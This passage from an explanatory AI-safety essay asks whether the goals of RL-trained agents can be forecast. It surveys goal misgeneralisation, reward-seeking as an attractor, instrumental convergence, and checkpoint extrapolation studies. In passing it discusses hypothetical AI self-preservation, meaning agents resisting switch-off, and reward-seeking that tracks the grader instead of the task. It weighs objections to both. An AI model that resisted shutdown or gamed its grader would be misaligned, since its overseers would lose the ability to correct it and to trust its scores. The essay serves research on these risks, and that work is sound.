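AlphaGo shows only that a stable goal is possible. A fixed reward doesn't guarantee one, as the agents that ran past the coin show, and some systems also change the reward. But inferring unpredictable goals from open-endedness requires a further premise, that the goals themselves keep changing in ways the observer can't foresee. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that an alignment check will fail over time, because that conclusion also requires a measure of how well the system matches human values.

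The novelty condition also sets no minimum size for prediction errors, so a system that meets it can still be predictable in practice. If the errors on successive artifacts were 1%, 1.5%, 1.75% and so on, always staying below 2%, each artifact would be harder to predict than the last and the condition would hold.

An open-ended system must be learnable, meaning that an observer's predictions of what it produces improve as the run goes on. This helps a forecaster only with the features the observer measures. If the cheese is always in the corner, watching the mouse for longer improves predictions of its route without revealing whether it wants the cheese or the corner. Hughes and colleagues add that an open-ended system need not explore everything, citing superhuman Go programs that lost to simple attacks. An observer could therefore watch for a very long time without seeing a situation in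 which two possible goals would lead to different behavior.

### Strategies, goals and tendencies

Predicting what an agent will do can mean several different kinds of forecast. A forecaster might try to predict a particular strategy, such as riding on a box to get into a fort. This kind of forecast is the hardest, and the surprises from digital evolution cast the most doubt on it.

Forecasting the content of a goal is a separate problem, and its difficulty varies. Latent policy gradients predicted the goals of agents that sought coloured shapes fairly well, without predicting their routes through the maze. But when language models set their own rewards, the same pipeline produced sixty different results, which suggests that such forecasts can also be nearly impossible.

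A third option is to predict only a broad tendency that selection favours in most runs. One example is the prediction that varied training favours reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking a "natural attractor" because keeping track of the grader's criteria is a reliable way to score well under almost any reward. A forecaster can therefore predict it without knowing which tasks will come up. Ecoffet and colleagues hoped open-ended searches might have regularities of this sort, but reward-seeking was not found in Olmo 3, so it does not appear in every run.

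The best-known forecast of a broad tendency is instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), both of whom Ecoffet and colleagues cite, argued that capable agents with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. An AI system that makes paperclips and one that proves theorems would both benefit from more computers, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

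For example, a mouse might come to a fork in a maze. The left passage leads to a single room, and a door locks behind the mouse if it enters. The right passage leads to a hall with four rooms. Each room contains a different object, and the forecaster knows only that the mouse wants one of the five. Four of the five possible goals would send the mouse right, so the forecaster can predict a right turn with 80% confidence. Being switched off is like entering the left passage, because it rules out most of the things an agent could want.

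There are good objections to using this as a forecast:

- **Training doesn't pick goals at random.** The 80% assumes that all five goals are equally likely. If nine training runs in ten produce a mouse that wants the object on the left, the mouse will usually turn left.
- **The agent has to plan.** A mouse that runs to the corner out of habit won't look for ways to stay switched on, however much they would help.
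- **The benefit has to arrive in time.** A model that cares only about its score on the current task has little use for computers it would receive next month.
- **The agent may not hold on to its goal.** Ecoffet and colleagues note that such arguments usually assume an optimizer strongly wedded to one objective. Open-ended search might instead produce agents that question what they were selected to want, as people sometimes do.

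Varied training could nevertheless strengthen the tendency. If gathering resources helps on most tasks, training will often reward it, as it would any habit that transfers between tasks. In a small example, agents in the keys-and-chests game kept collecting useless keys because training had turned a means into something they pursued for its own sake. This falls far short of showing that a capable AI system would resist being switched off.

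### Extending a run from its beginning

A forecaster could also watch the start of a training run and extend the trend. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared language models' weights (their adjustable numbers) before and after reinforcement learning. For each block of weights, they kept only the strongest pattern of change. Adding just these patterns to the original model recovered about 99% of the trained model's reasoning performance on average.

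The patterns also developed along nearly straight lines, so Cai and colleagues extended the lines from early checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. In one run, a model 40% of the way through training averaged 46.3% on six benchmarks. The extrapolated model averaged 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained model. With two other training algorithms, the extrapolated model scored about two points below the fully trained one. The method uses the fully trained model's accuracy on one benchmark as a target, so that figure must be known or guessed beforehand.

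The models' writing changes in a similarly regular way. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model assigned to each word in a fixed set of texts as it trained. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more probable. The researchers attribute these linear trends to noisy rewards, from which a model can learn only the most frequent patterns, so later training mostly reinforces directions set early on.

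We can't use a forecast of scores to distinguish between goals that earn the same score. If goals developed the way scores do, we could learn a lot about the final checkpoint's goals from an early one.

Two models can also get the same score with quite different weights. In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the first 75 of 500 training steps to extrapolate the final model. The extrapolated model scored 71.6% on a mathematics benchmark, and the fully trained one scored 71.5%. However, the predicted change in the weights was 2.7 times as large as the real change and pointed in a rather different direction, with a similarity of 0.35 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The two models might therefore behave differently in situations the benchmarks don't cover. Extrapolating too far can even ruin a model. One model scored 73.9% before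 training and 84.7% when extrapolated from step 50 to step 500, but only 22.7% when extrapolated to step 1,000.

One advantage of forecasting the weights rather than the score is that it produces a working model. Before finishing the training, researchers could test that model in situations where the candidate goals lead to different choices. The published work evaluates extrapolated models only by benchmark scores. It also uses fixed sets of problems, whereas in a coevolving run the tasks change with the agent, and the direction of training may change with them. Some goals also switch abruptly, as with the mouse that Elliott and colleagues studied, and a linear extrapolation from its corner stage would have missed the switch.

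Even the reward is hard to forecast. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with the settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.66 on the smooth curves of prediction error from earlier kinds of training, but 0.43 on reward curves from reinforcement learning. No method reliably identified the runs that would later fail.

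### What a forecaster can use

Results from other training runs often predict a new run better than theory does. When Zhao and colleagues showed forecasters related runs, the forecasters' error on the smooth curves fell by 39%. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) compared which mathematics problems 18 training runs, built on two small language models, had learned to solve. The problems one run had improved on helped predict the improvements in a new run from the same starting model, with correlations of 0.52 for one model and 0.34 for the other. The best single predictor that didn't require such a run was a larger model's success rate on the same problems, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.22.

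The average improvements from the two starting models correlated at only 0.25, so a stand-in for the real model may be misleading. Duan measured abilities, and goals may be more or less repeatable than abilities. Researchers could still use the same design to study goals, by training several agents from the same starting point and giving them all the same choices, such as whether to go to the cheese or the corner.

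A handful of runs can easily miss a rare outcome. If one run in ten ends with a different goal, a set of five runs will miss it 59% of the time, and a set of 20 will miss it 12% of the time. When full runs are too expensive, Ecoffet and colleagues suggest copying one run partway through and continuing each copy with a different random seed. If the copies end up with different goals, the agent's state at the point of copying had not yet determined its final goal. Repeating this from later checkpoints would show roughly when it does.

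Checkpoints are useful for studying goals only if researchers test them in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different behavior. Højmark and colleagues did this by applying their test of opposite beliefs to four checkpoints from the o3 run. In a coevolving run, researchers have to add candidate goals as new tasks appear. Once a cat enters the maze, for example, "stay away from the cat" becomes another goal the mouse might have learned.

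Forecasters could also score their predictions with the table of errors from the formal definition. At each checkpoint, they would record the choices they expect the agent to make in these tests at every later checkpoint, then fill in the errors as training continues. If the errors shrink down the columns, forecasters are learning about the agent's goal as well as its tactics from watching the run. If the errors also stay small along the rows, the goal is predictable well ahead of time, even if the agent's tactics remain surprising.
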